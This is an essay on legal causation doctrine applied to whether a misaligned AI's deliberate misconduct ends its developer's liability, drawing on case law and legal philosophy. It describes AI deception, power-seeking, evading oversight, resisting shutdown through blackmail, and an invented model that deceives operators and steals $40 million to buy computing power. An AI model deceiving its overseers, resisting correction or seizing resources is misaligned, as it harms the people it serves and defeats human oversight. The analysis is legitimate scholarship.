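# Whether a misaligned AI's deliberate actions break the chain of responsibility from its developers

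## What it means for a later act to break the chain of responsibility

In law, and often in everyday moral thinking, a person can help cause a harm without being responsible for it, because someone else's act came between their conduct and the harm. Lawyers call this an intervening act. If it ends the defendant's responsibility, they call it a *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "a new act coming in between") or, in the United States, a superseding cause, and they describe it as breaking the chain from the conduct to the harm.

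Courts developed the doctrine in cases about thieves, careless doctors, freak storms and injured people who took foolish risks. AI systems that act on their own for long stretches now raise the same issue. If a developer releases a system that then deceives people, or takes money and access that nobody offered it, does that conduct break the chain of responsibility back to the developer, or is it a consequence of the release? The first real example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

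### Factual cause and legal cause

Courts in the English-speaking world usually analyze causation in two steps. They first ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If not, that conduct is a factual cause of the harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing was not enough and threw out the longer sentence. It gave the example of a baseball game in which the first batter hits a home run. If his team wins 1–0, the win resulted from the home run, but nobody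 would say that if the team won 5–2.

The "but for" test fails when two acts are each enough to cause the harm. If two hunters, acting separately, shoot a third through the heart at the same moment, the test counts neither shot as a cause, because the victim would have died from the other one alone. That can't be right. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Causation in the Law*, sets out the best-known repair, which counts conduct as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm, as each shot was.

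The more serious problem is that any event has far too many factual causes. The league's decision to schedule the game was also a factual cause of that 1–0 win. In *Spencer v Wincanton Holdings Ltd (Wincanton Logistics Ltd)*, a 2009 English appeal, the court observed that the consequences of an act are endless, in fact and in logic, and that the law sets a limit where going further would be unfair. Courts therefore take a second step and decide whether to treat a factual cause as a ground of responsibility as well. A factual cause that passes this step is called a legal cause, or a proximate cause in American usage.

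The two steps led to different results in the UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021). A woman asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and Dr Khan negligently led her to believe that she did not. She later had a son with haemophilia and autism, which are unrelated conditions. If she had known she carried the gene, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy, so the mistake was a factual cause of the birth and all the resulting costs. The Court made Dr Khan pay only the costs of the haemophilia, since that was the risk the patient had asked about. The lead judgment based this limit on the scope of the doctor's duty. It treated whether there was a "different effective cause" as a separate question, and intervening acts fall under that question.

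### When a later act breaks the chain

Gardner gives two examples. In one, a man stabs someone who would survive if he reached hospital, but a bridge collapses under the ambulance and the victim drowns. In the other, a burglar breaks into a house, and the police officer who comes to investigate steals the owner's wallet. The stabbing put the victim on the bridge and the burglary brought the officer to the house, so both are factual causes of what followed. Courts would still be unlikely to hold the stabber responsible for the drowning or the burglar for the stolen wallet. The metaphor of a broken chain is therefore slightly misleading, because the later event ends the earlier party's responsibility for that particular harm but leaves the causal link in place.

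How the harm came about also matters. Suppose the stabbing took place on a dockside, where anyone could foresee that the victim might stagger into the water. Drowning is then a foreseeable kind of death, but the stabber can still argue that the bridge's collapse broke the chain of responsibility, because it caused this drowning in an extraordinary way.

An intervening act can be an event such as a storm or a bridge collapse, something the injured person does, such as jumping down a flight of stairs on a leg weakened in the accident, or the conduct of a third party. The third category is the one that matters for AI. According to CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide from a Hong Kong legal information service, courts judging a third party's conduct consider how unreasonable it was, whether anyone could have expected it, and whether the defendant had a duty to guard against it. For example, a decorator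 who leaves the door unlocked is liable for a burglary that follows, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

Two English fraud cases, a century apart, show how much depends on that duty. In *Logix Aero Ireland Limited v Siam Aero Repair Company Limited* (2026), a Court of Appeal case, fraudsters joined the email exchange between the buyer and the seller of two aircraft engines, using addresses that ended in ".co" instead of ".com". They swapped the bank details, and the buyer paid US$824,900 into an account in Vietnam. The buyer sued the seller for unwittingly sending confidential documents to the fraudsters. Neither side disputed that the fraud would have failed without those documents, but the buyer still lost. The judges held that the seller's emails had been part of the opportunity for the fraud, but that the fraudsters had caused the loss.

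The buyer had relied on a 1918 House of Lords decision with the opposite outcome. A firm signed a cheque with blank spaces in it, a clerk altered the amount from £2 to £120, and the firm had to bear the loss. In both cases a criminal acted deliberately after someone else's lapse. But a customer who draws a cheque owes the bank a duty to take care against forgery, the kind of wrong that occurred, whereas the confidentiality clause in the engine sale mainly protected commercial secrets from competitors.

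Courts also look at who the later actor is. Michael Moore's *Causation in the Law* (a separate essay with the same title, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) lists what Anglo-American law requires for a human being's act to break the chain. The person must act after the defendant, contribute significantly to the harm, and have a motive that the defendant did not supply. They must be seriously culpable, which usually means that they intended the harm. They must also act voluntarily and without coercion, and be a responsible agent, which rules out small children, the insane and the very drunk. An AI could easily meet the conditions about timing and contribution, but it is less clear whether it could be culpable or a responsible agent.

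A defendant who succeeds with this argument avoids all liability, even if the original carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm, so the burden of proof can be heavy. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove that the third party acted later, that a reasonable person would find the act highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that the harm differed in kind from what the defendant's own conduct could be expected to produce. Under a companion instruction for crimes and intentional wrongs, *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defense depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit such an act. Both instructions have a blank for the third party's name, and much of the dispute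 about misaligned AI is over whether a model could ever be named there.

If the defence fails, the later wrongdoer is still liable. Ordinarily, everyone who contributed substantially is liable for all of the damages.

### Four things that "responsibility" covers

People who argue about whether a developer is "responsible" for what its AI did often mean different things by the word. It can mean having caused the harm, being to blame for it, owing compensation for it, or being liable to punishment.

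Causing harm, being to blame for it and being liable for it are often separate. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused an injury but is not to blame, since blame normally requires some control over what happened and some chance of knowing better. A delivery driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message has caused the injury, is to blame, and may face prosecution. The driver's employer did none of this but may still owe the cyclist money. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, where one party pays for another's wrong because of the relation between them. As Gardner notes, the law sometimes goes further and makes people answer for an animal or a machine that they own or control, regardless of their own part in causing the harm. Where such a rule applies, whether a later act broke the chain makes little difference to who is liable.

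A criminal conviction for causing a result generally requires both factual and legal cause, but many crimes, including attempt and conspiracy, require no result. Burrage, for example, avoided the twenty-year minimum but was still guilty of selling heroin.

An act that breaks the chain therefore ends only the earlier party's liability to pay or be punished for a particular harm, where that liability depended on having caused it. The earlier party's conduct is still a factual cause of the harm, and the earlier party can still be blamed for having been reckless.

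### Misalignment, deception and power-seeking

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. An automatic process adjusts a vast number of internal values until the model's outputs score well, but developers have no sure way to tell what the trained model will pursue outside training. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Here, a system has an "aim" if its behaviour keeps heading towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, whether or not it is conscious or has feelings.

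Two kinds of behaviour make misalignment dangerous. Strategic deception means misleading developers or users to achieve an aim, for example by behaving well only when tested. Power-seeking means gathering money, computing power, access or freedom from supervision, which are useful for almost any aim a system might have.

Apparently deliberate misconduct by an AI doesn't look much like a fault in a machine. When a payment system misplaces a decimal point and sends $4,000 instead of $40, the error serves no purpose, and the system would make it just as readily with an auditor watching. When a system falsifies its records only if nobody is checking them, its behaviour depends on who is watching, and it gains something from the falsehood. In a human employee, those are signs of a deliberate act, so people naturally describe the system as choosing to falsify its records. Whether that description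 is correct is a separate question.

The behaviour is well documented, at least in the laboratory. Musheno reports in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that models in staged tests have concealed their capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to reach goals under pressure. Musheno adds that studies have not shown released models to have lasting objectives incompatible with human control. Staged tests show what a model can do in situations designed to provoke such behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do in ordinary use.

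Official risk lists tend to group loss of control with ordinary faults. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 international AI safety report places loss of control under "malfunctions", along with fabricated information and flawed code. This classification is not a theory of liability. Still, malfunctioning products are familiar in law, and no one thinks a faulty brake breaks the chain of responsibility back to its manufacturer.

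### An invented example

Suppose a company has trained a new model, and the company's tests suggest that the model hides its aims. The company releases it because a rival is two weeks from releasing its own. The model deceives its operators and moves 40 million dollars out of customers' accounts to buy computing power. The company is both the model's developer and its deployer.

Factual cause is easy to establish, because the model would not have taken the money if the company had held it back. The difficulty lies in the second step, and in the fact that no other human being acted between the release and the theft. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a developer who pleads *novus actus interveniens* because a user "jailbroke" the model, that is, got round its safeguards. That user is a person who could, in principle, be found and sued. In the invented example nobody jailbroke the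 model, so the only possible intervening party is the model itself.

Fraudsters who break the chain remain liable, even if nobody ever catches them. A model cannot be liable, because it lacks the legal personality that human beings, companies and states have. If its act broke the chain, the customers might have nobody to hold to account. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on private law, points out that if an AI can count as an intervening agent, people have an incentive to use one to avoid liability.

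### The three views

One view, which goes back to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is that a later act breaks the chain of responsibility if it is free, deliberate and informed. If the model's act of stealing met those conditions, then on this view the company is not responsible for the loss, however unwise it was to release the model.

Another view treats the AI as its developers' instrument. On this view, the model that took the money was a tool, or at most an innocent agent, like a messenger who carries a parcel without knowing what is in it. The theft then counts as the company's own act.

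On the remaining view, a person stays responsible if the later act is the kind of risk that made their own conduct wrongful. If the danger of releasing this model was that it might deceive people and take what it wanted, the company is still responsible when the model does so. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this view to AI systems with a high-risk design, calling their harmful acts "the very materialization of the risk the developer created".

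The views differ on whether a trained AI can act freely at all, and on whether that matters. They also differ on how much depends on what the company could foresee, given that the model was working to mislead it. Even people who share a view may disagree about whether pressure from a rival two weeks from release reduces the company's responsibility.

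## The view that a free and deliberate act breaks the chain

The classic defence of this view is Hart and Honoré's book *Causation in the Law* (1959; second edition 1985). Many American scholars of the time thought that the courts' second step, from factual cause to legal cause, was really a policy decision. In their view, judges decided who ought to pay, then called that person's conduct the proximate cause. Hart and Honoré answered that judges mostly rely on the same principles as anyone else who asks what caused something, and that these principles give free choices a special place.

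One of their examples is a forest fire. A man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die out when a stranger, unconnected with him, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The smoker was careless, and there would have been no fire without him, but most people would say that the stranger burned down the forest. If an ordinary breeze had fanned the flames instead, with the same physical effect as the petrol, they would say that the smoker burned it down, because nobody chose to spread the fire.

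English judges still quote Hart and Honoré's statement of the principle for criminal law, most recently in the Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026). A "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally ends the first person's criminal responsibility, provided that the second "intends to exploit the situation created by the first" and the two are not working together. The word "normally" allows exceptions for people who have a duty to guard against wrongdoers, such as the decorator who left the door unlocked. The later act does not have to be a surprise, so even if the smoker had noticed the stranger hanging about with a can of petrol, the stranger would still be responsible for burning down the forest.

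### Why responsibility would stop at a choice

Part of the argument is about how people explain harm. Hart and Honoré call a deliberate act both "a barrier and a goal" in the search for causes, because people trace a harm back through physical events until they reach such an act and rarely go further. If a man dies with arsenic in his body, "arsenic" is a poor explanation of his death, because people want to know how it got there. Once they learn that someone deliberately put it in his tea, they usually don't go on to name the shop that sold it.

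A second reason to stop at the later choice is fairness, since doing so keeps each person's responsibility roughly within what that person controls. Almost anything a person does gives someone else an opportunity to do harm. A shop that sells kitchen knives will eventually sell one to somebody who uses it in a stabbing. If the shop's owner were as responsible for the stabbing as the attacker, what people could safely do would depend on the worst choices their customers and neighbours might make.

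The deepest reason concerns the person who makes the later choice. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom the Court of Appeal also quotes, argued that I may make you much more likely to do something by urging you to do it, telling you that it is in your interest, or even telling you that it is your duty. But I don't cause you to do it in the way that I cause water to boil by putting the kettle on the stove. Tracing the harm through your decision to my advice would treat you as a mere event, like a stage in the heating of the water. In their second edition, Hart and Honoré add that people come to see themselves as separate persons, with characters of their own, largely by looking at what they have brought about without anyone else's intervention. A law that attributed everyone's acts to whoever had influenced them would undermine this sense of themselves.

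### When an act is not free

Hart and Honoré set a demanding standard for a free act. Someone can act intentionally, and even skilfully, without meeting it.

Ignorance is the simplest case. A nurse who gives an injection without knowing that somebody has filled the syringe with poison intends to give the injection but has not chosen to poison anyone, so the death traces back to the person who filled the syringe. The same is true when someone acts by mistake, whether or not anyone deliberately caused the mistake.

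Coercion and necessity work differently, because the person knows exactly what is happening but has no acceptable alternative. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market hall. It landed on a stall, and a bystander threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It then landed on another stall, whose owner did the same, and it exploded in Scott's face and put out his eye. Shepherd was liable even though two other people had thrown the firework on purpose, because they were getting rid of a danger he had created. A captain who throws cargo overboard to save a sinking ship also acts knowingly but without an acceptable alternative, and so does someone who acts under a legal duty.

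Immaturity and mental disorder can also keep an act from being free and deliberate, even without deception or threats. A five-year-old who fires a gun that an adult left loaded may want to pull the trigger, but lacks the understanding and self-control that would make it fair for responsibility to stop with the child. Reflexes and panicked reactions are not free and deliberate either, because the person hardly decides anything.

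### A man who injected himself

The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2007. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, reprints the agreed facts. Simon Kennedy lived in a hostel, where another resident, Marco Bosque, asked him for something to help him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed Bosque a syringe ready for use. Bosque injected himself, gave the syringe back and soon stopped breathing.

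A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, and the House of Lords quashed the conviction. Bosque was an adult who knew what was in the syringe and could have declined to use it. The judges held that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug and dies.

Bosque's act was easy to foresee, since Kennedy had filled the syringe for that purpose. The House of Lords also overruled an earlier decision, *R v Rogers*, in which the defendant had held a belt tight around a man's arm while the man injected himself. On this view, an act is still a person's own choice even if someone else foresaw it and physically helped as it happened.

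Kennedy was not guilty as Bosque's accomplice either. Williams had argued that the law needed a separate category of accomplices because it did not regard people who encourage or help a crime as causing it. But a person can only be an accomplice to a crime, and Bosque had not committed one by injecting himself. Kennedy had still broken the law by supplying heroin, but nobody was criminally responsible for the death.

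### How much the person must know

The *Field* case tested what counts as an "informed" act. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher of 69, died in 2015 after drinking whisky and taking a prescribed sedative. Benjamin Field had pretended to love him and persuaded him to change his will. According to the Court of Appeal, the jury found that Field gave him the whisky in person, intending it to kill him. Farquhar drank it willingly, unaware that Field meant to kill him.

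In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction. It reasoned that Farquhar thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him, so Field's secret intention had changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing. It compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him. In April 2026 a different panel of the court disagreed and quashed the conviction. Farquhar often drank whisky, and there was no evidence that he had relied on Field to keep him safe in the way the swimmer relied on the promise. The judges added that the murder case would have been "perfectly straightforward" if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, because Farquhar would not have known how dangerous the whisky was. But the trial judge had not asked the jury to decide whether Field had done so.

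The prosecution appealed, and in December 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the appeal. Field faces a retrial. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the court held that *Kennedy* remains good law and that a supplier's secret wish for the drinker to die does not by itself make the drinker's decision uninformed. So a person can make an informed choice without knowing the motives of everyone else involved. But a drug hidden in the glass would be different, because it changes what the person is doing.

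### Police officers who fired back

The facts of the Court of Appeal case *R v Pagett* (1983) show the limit of this principle. In June 1980 David Pagett, armed with a shotgun, seized Gail Kinchen, a sixteen-year-old who was six months pregnant by him, and took her to his flat in Birmingham. Police surrounded the building. Pagett came out onto an almost completely dark staircase, pushing Kinchen in front of him, and fired at two officers. The officers instinctively fired nine shots back, without taking particular aim. Three bullets hit Kinchen, and she died of her wounds.

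The officers who fired those three bullets were trained adults who meant to shoot. Pagett argued that their act had broken the chain, but the court upheld his conviction for manslaughter. To break the chain, an act has to be "so independent of the act of the accused" that it should count in law as the cause instead of the accused's act. Returning fire to save one's own life, or as part of a police officer's duty, is not independent in that way if the accused started the shooting.

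Several of Hart and Honoré's conditions independently give the same result. The officers' lives were in danger, they had a duty to stop an armed man, and they could not see that he was using the girl as a shield.

### The conditions applied to the model that stole

In the invented example, each condition the model fails to meet helps the customers whose money it took, because the company remains responsible for an act that isn't free. To use this defence, the company would have to argue that its product understood what it was doing and freely chose to do it.

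The company's argument would probably be strongest on knowledge. A model that misleads its operators about a transfer behaves as though it has registered that they would stop the transfer if they knew. After *Field*, it wouldn't matter that the model didn't know why the company had released it. But a mistake about whether the money was real would matter. Developers often test models in staged environments with invented customers and accounts. If the model's behaviour depended on treating the bank's live system as another such test, it would not have been informed, and it would have been closer to the officers on the dark stairs than to Bosque. The transfers might be identical in both cases, so telling them apart would require evidence of what the model had represented to itself. Its own account would be poor evidence, since it had already deceived people.

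Nobody threatened the model in the example. *Pagett* would hardly apply even if the company had told the model that it would be shut down the next day, and the model had taken the money to pay for computers on which to keep running. The theft would then look a little like self-preservation, with the company as the source of the danger, but robbing bank customers is hardly a reasonable response to an attack, even if a model has an interest in survival, which is doubtful. Necessity fails too, because nothing in the example suggests that the model needed the computing power to prevent a greater harm.

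Immaturity is harder to judge. Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (*Texas Law Review*, 2017) compares new learning software to a child's brain, ready for experience to shape. The comparison suited the systems of that time more than it suits a model that can explain the law of theft better than most adults. But the law excuses young children partly because they cannot yet govern themselves by what they know, and a model's extensive knowledge doesn't prove that it can. It may be able to recite the rule against stealing even though its training never made that rule influence what it does.

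The remaining conditions are that the later actor is "a second person", isn't working with the first, and intends to exploit the situation. The model was not carrying out a plan of the company's, and it exploited the access the company had given it. But it may not be a second person. The exceptions in *Kennedy* cover the young, the vulnerable, and people acting under duress or by mistake. The company can't rely on the absence of machines from that list, because the rule itself applies only to "informed adults of sound mind". The conditions were also designed for human beings, not to settle whether aims that came from training can count as the model's own.

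### The suggestion that AI could be a superseding cause

American courts once drew much the same line as Hart and Honoré. Kowert describes an old Kentucky case in which a railway negligently derailed a tank car and spilled gasoline into a street, where it exploded. The court held that the railway would escape liability if someone had lit the gasoline on purpose, but not if a man had carelessly set it off while lighting a cigar.

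Some writers thought that a learning machine might be like the man with the match. In 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer suggested that what an AI learns after its designers release it might count as a superseding cause of the harm it does. He reasoned that developers train such a system more than they program it, so they cannot predict how it will solve problems.

That argument is weaker than it looks. It relies on the system being unpredictable, whereas Hart and Honoré's relies on the later actor being free. A freak storm is unpredictable though nobody chooses it, and Bosque's injection was chosen but entirely predictable. The argument also becomes less persuasive as people learn what to expect, and a company could hardly use it if its own tests had pointed to hidden aims.

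Kowert doubted that the doctrine would fully protect developers in any case. Most American courts no longer treated deliberate wrongdoing as automatically breaking the chain. They asked instead whether the harm was foreseeable, although some still gave extra weight to crimes. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, knocking a worker into a vat of boiling liquid. The court let a jury decide whether the site's contractor was liable, because the contractor did not have to foresee exactly how the accident would happen. Kowert expected courts to treat unpredictable software similarly, with juries dividing the fault between the developer and the others involved, and developers seldom escaping liability entirely.

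The article predates today's large language models, and most of its examples involve a person doing something foolish or malicious around a machine, such as knocking a delivery drone out of the sky with a baseball. These examples offer little guidance on a system that deceives its own developer. But the trend in the case law that Kowert describes is unfavorable to any defendant who argues that a later act broke the chain of responsibility.

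Today the suggestion appears mostly as a warning. *Legal Causation and AI* identifies two core problems that AI poses for causation in private law, its autonomy and the difficulty of proving what happened inside an opaque system. It considers whether AI might justify departing from the ordinary rules, which falls well short of arguing that developers should go free. It is hard to find anyone who now openly defends the full claim that an AI's free choice should end its developer's responsibility. The principle itself is still well accepted, as the Supreme Court's decision in *Field* shows, but its defenders apply it to human beings.

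### Feinberg's objection

In "Causing Voluntary Actions", an essay in *Doing and Deserving* (1970), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued against the idea that a voluntary act cannot have been caused by another person. He argued that people say all the time that one person caused another to act voluntarily, and that they mean it. An employer who doubles the pay for night shifts causes more staff to volunteer for them, and nobody concludes that the volunteers were coerced or confused.

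This is awkward for Hart and Honoré, who had appealed to ordinary speech. Feinberg thought the main question is how expectable the later act was. The more expectable it was, voluntary or not, the less it breaks the chain from the earlier party. His view would explain why the stranger with the petrol seems to break the chain, because strangers rarely do that sort of thing. It would also count heavily against the company in the invented example, which had test results warning it about the model.

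Hart and Honoré accept in reply that the pay rise influenced the staff, but they distinguish giving people a reason to act from making them act, as a threat or a lie does. They also accept that someone who persuades or helps a wrongdoer, or provides the opportunity for the wrong, can be liable for doing so, but they deny that this is the same as causing the harm. The distinction is worth keeping, since without it every adviser would count as having caused whatever their advice led to. But it works less well for AI. The law on accomplices covers people who help a human thief, but if a model cannot commit a crime, its developer cannot be an accomplice to one, just as Kennedy could not.

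Feinberg's alternative also has a drawback. Bosque's injection was about as predictable as a human act can be, so his test would tend to support convicting Kennedy. Anyone who thinks the House of Lords was right has to give Bosque's choice some weight, however predictable it was.

### Moore's objection

Michael Moore, whose list of the legal conditions for an intervening human act appeared earlier, doesn't believe that those conditions describe causation. He argues in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) that causation is a natural relation between events, and that choices are no different from other events in this respect. If a choice has causes, the causal chain runs through it. Even if a choice had no causes, the earlier act would still have contributed to the result. The stranger's petrol, for example, would not have caught fire without the smoker's flames.

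This seems right as a point about causation, and it fits what Gardner says about the metaphor of a broken chain. Defenders of the principle can concede it. Williams said only that a chosen act starts a new chain "within the doctrine of responsibility", and Lord Bingham said in *Kennedy* that causation is "not a single, unvarying concept". On this reading, the principle is a rule about who should answer for a harm, and it doesn't imply that human choices are exempt from the laws of nature.

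The reply preserves the principle but makes it depend more on its moral justification. If the causal facts don't require responsibility to stop at a choice, someone has to explain why it should, and Hart and Honoré's explanation is about what people owe one another. Letting responsibility rest with Bosque respected him as someone entitled to run his own life, even badly. A defender of the AI version has much more to prove, because it isn't obvious that tracing the theft back past a model to the company would wrong the model.

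The argument from fairness is also much weaker here. It is unfair to make people answer for strangers they cannot control, but the company trained this model, tested it and could have kept it switched off. A defender might reply that parents also shape their children, yet are not responsible for everything those children do as adults. That is true, but an adult child has become a person who can be asked to answer for a theft, and the defender would have to show that a model can become one too.

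The fact that the view might leave the customers with nobody to hold to account is not enough reason to reject it. Nobody was held responsible for Bosque's death, and the House of Lords still thought the result was right.

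## The view that the AI remains its developers' instrument

People who doubt that a model can be a "second person" in Hart and Honoré's sense often think of AI as a tool, which no more breaks the chain of responsibility than the bent wire a burglar uses to open a lock. On this view, human beings built the AI and decided what it should work towards, so they should answer for what it does, however much its misconduct looks like a choice. But unlike the wire, which goes where the burglar pushes it, a misaligned AI by definition pursues something its developers did not intend. Anyone who holds the instrument view has to explain how an AI can be its developers' instrument while it works against their wishes.

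### Hilbert's five layers

The most detailed recent attempt to defend this view is Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hilbert is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and he openly wants companies to be held responsible for their systems.

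His argument starts from how machine learning works. A programmer ordinarily writes the procedure that a computer applies to data, but in machine learning a person supplies data and a goal, and the computer works out the procedure. The goal is an objective function, a formula that scores the system's outputs during training, and somebody has to choose it before learning can begin.

Hilbert argues that people set the objective in every main type of machine learning. For a system that sorts images, they label the examples and decide how to penalise wrong answers. For one that plays Atari games, they decide what counts as a reward. For a chatbot, they first choose the task of predicting the next bit of text, and later use human judgments of its answers as the reward. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels anything, a researcher decides what the system should optimise. Hilbert compares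 these systems to an employee who chooses how to meet the boss's objectives but is still following orders.

He then distinguishes the goal, which the formula encodes, from the intention, which belongs to the person who chose the formula and endorses it. He also identifies four more layers of human choice, which the table below applies to the invented company whose model stole 40 million dollars.

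| Layer | Who chooses | What they choose | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and developers | The score that training tries to raise | The company decides what to reward |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developers | Data, design and feedback | The company's training yields a model that seems to hide its aims |
| 2. Deployment | Provider or deployer | Uses, audience, standing instructions and safeguards | The company releases the model with access to customers' accounts |
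| 3. Use | Users | Prompts and instructions | The operators give the model its tasks |
| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and step in | Nobody notices the transfers in time |

Hilbert sees no gap in the chain between people and the AI's output, because people make choices at every layer. They differ in how specifically they intended that output, and their responsibility varies accordingly.

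Hilbert explains the grading with dice. A manufacturer who makes a die that can land only one way intends the result of every throw, while one who makes a fair six-sided die intends the range of results but no particular one. Suppose that throwing the same number five times in a row would cause some damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01 percent, which is about right for one chosen number, such as five sixes, but the chance for any number is about 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,296. The manufacturer can calculate either chance beforehand, and a clear warning might shift responsibility to whoever keeps throwing.

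In this analogy, a large language model is a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developers shape the odds of the words it produces for a given user, but they don't pick them. Hilbert grades their responsibility for the rare bad results by what they knew or should have known, using criminal law's levels of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

The die analogy suits a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous medical advice better than it suits the model in the invented example, because a die's odds don't change when nobody is watching. If a model behaves well only when tested, its developers can't learn how often it will misbehave in use by testing it repeatedly in the laboratory.

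According to Hilbert, the chain of responsibility would break only if a system could replace its own objective with goals that nobody could trace, even indirectly, to human input. He says that no existing system can do this, and that a system with this ability would no longer be machine learning as we know it. Using one AI to score another during training does not break the chain, because people gave the scoring AI its task.

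On this view, an AI that serves a human goal by ugly means is still its developers' instrument. Hilbert cites an experiment in which, by his account, over 80 percent of leading language models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so whoever gives a system a goal also gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Hilbert thinks this increases the responsibility of whoever set the goal.

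### Kim's case against AI as an agent

In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) defends a similar position within tort law, which makes people pay compensation for wrongs such as negligence. She objects to describing AI as autonomous and unpredictable, as European Union policy papers often did at the time. She fears that lawmakers who accept this description will underestimate how much people can do to prevent harm, and that courts will fail to connect particular harms to the people behind them.

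According to Kim, a self-driving car that leaves the road has carried out a calculation that depends on its design, its training data and what its sensors picked up, and it would do the same again under exactly the same conditions. She calls this automation and reserves "autonomy" for beings with intentions and a will.

Kim compares AI to a brick that falls on a pedestrian. Gravity contributed to the harm, and perhaps so did a bad builder, the pedestrian's choice of route, or somebody who dropped the brick on purpose. Nobody would say the brick did wrong. She therefore prefers to speak of "AI-mediated" harm instead of harm that AI causes. People still control AI systems, but that control is spread among many of them, which makes it hard to say who owes what. Courts already have methods for such cases. Some make a defendant pay in full if they more likely than not caused the loss, and others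 make each defendant pay in proportion to the likelihood that they caused it.

This is a good answer to anyone who argues that if nobody predicted a harm, nobody could have prevented it. But Kim also claims that a machine-learning system cannot violate its instructions, since a computer cannot dismiss the cost function that its developers trained it with. (A cost function is an objective function that training tries to lower.) The premise is true, but it doesn't establish the conclusion, because the cost function shapes the model during training and the released model doesn't normally use it. A model can do well on its cost function throughout training and afterwards behave in ways that would horrify the developers who wrote that function.

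Kim also wrote at a time when she could say that language models only generated likely sequences of words. Companies now let them run programs, send email and spend money. The comparison with a brick fits less well if a model can look for ways to reach a goal.

### Poisoners, animal keepers and employers

Lawyers who call AI an instrument often borrow from older rules about people who do harm through something or someone else. Those rules differ more than they appear to, and some don't treat the one who acts as an instrument.

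*R v Michael* (1840) illustrates the rule about innocent agents. Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son. She gave his nurse about an ounce of laudanum, a poisonous opium preparation, and told her to give him a teaspoonful every night as medicine. According to LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, a summary of the case that carries the wrong title, the nurse decided that he didn't need it. Legum's *R. v. Michael* reports that she left the bottle on the mantelpiece, and another child found it and gave the baby some, which killed him. The court held that his mother had caused his death.

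Michael had not planned for the other child to give her son the poison, but that didn't excuse her, because she had intended his death and an innocent person had caused it. By the same reasoning, a criminal who sets a model to steal from a bank can't escape liability by pointing out that the model worked out for itself how to break in. *Operational Agency* calls AI the "quintessential" innocent agent for this reason, and cites an American federal statute that punishes anyone who willfully causes a blameless intermediary to commit a crime.

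But the invented company did not want anyone to steal the money. If Michael had honestly mistaken the laudanum for medicine, she would have been guilty of carelessness at most, not murder, even though the child who gave it was innocent. In *Field*, the Court of Appeal accepted that the defendant meant to kill and had to decide whether the drinker's choice was informed. A misaligned AI presents the opposite difficulty, because it may be easy to show that the agent is innocent, but there is no guilty principal behind it.

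American law generally holds the keeper of a wild animal liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper intended no harm and took every care. It treats a dog's owner similarly if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous. The injured person sues the keeper because the animal is property and can't be a defendant. But a dog that bites acts for its own reasons, often to its owner's dismay, rather than carrying out the owner's plan, so it is a better analogy for a misaligned AI than Michael's nurse.

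*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes extending the rule for farm animals to AI, so that courts would not have to work out what an AI intended. In the invented example, the tests that pointed to hidden aims would be like a report that a dog had already bitten someone. But according to the post, such rules generally cover compensation, not crime. They also make the keeper liable, not the breeder, and Hilbert himself places responsibility for a wild animal on the layers of deployment, use and supervision. If one company trained a model and another ran it, the second would be liable under this rule, and customers would need other grounds to sue the developer.

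Employers can be liable even for wrongs their employees commit deliberately. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), one of the cases Hilbert cites, a drunken Coast Guard sailor returned to his ship at night and turned the valves of the dry dock holding it. The dock flooded and the ship slid off its blocks. Although the sailor was not acting for the government's benefit, the government had to pay because such damage was a characteristic risk of having a crew come and go.

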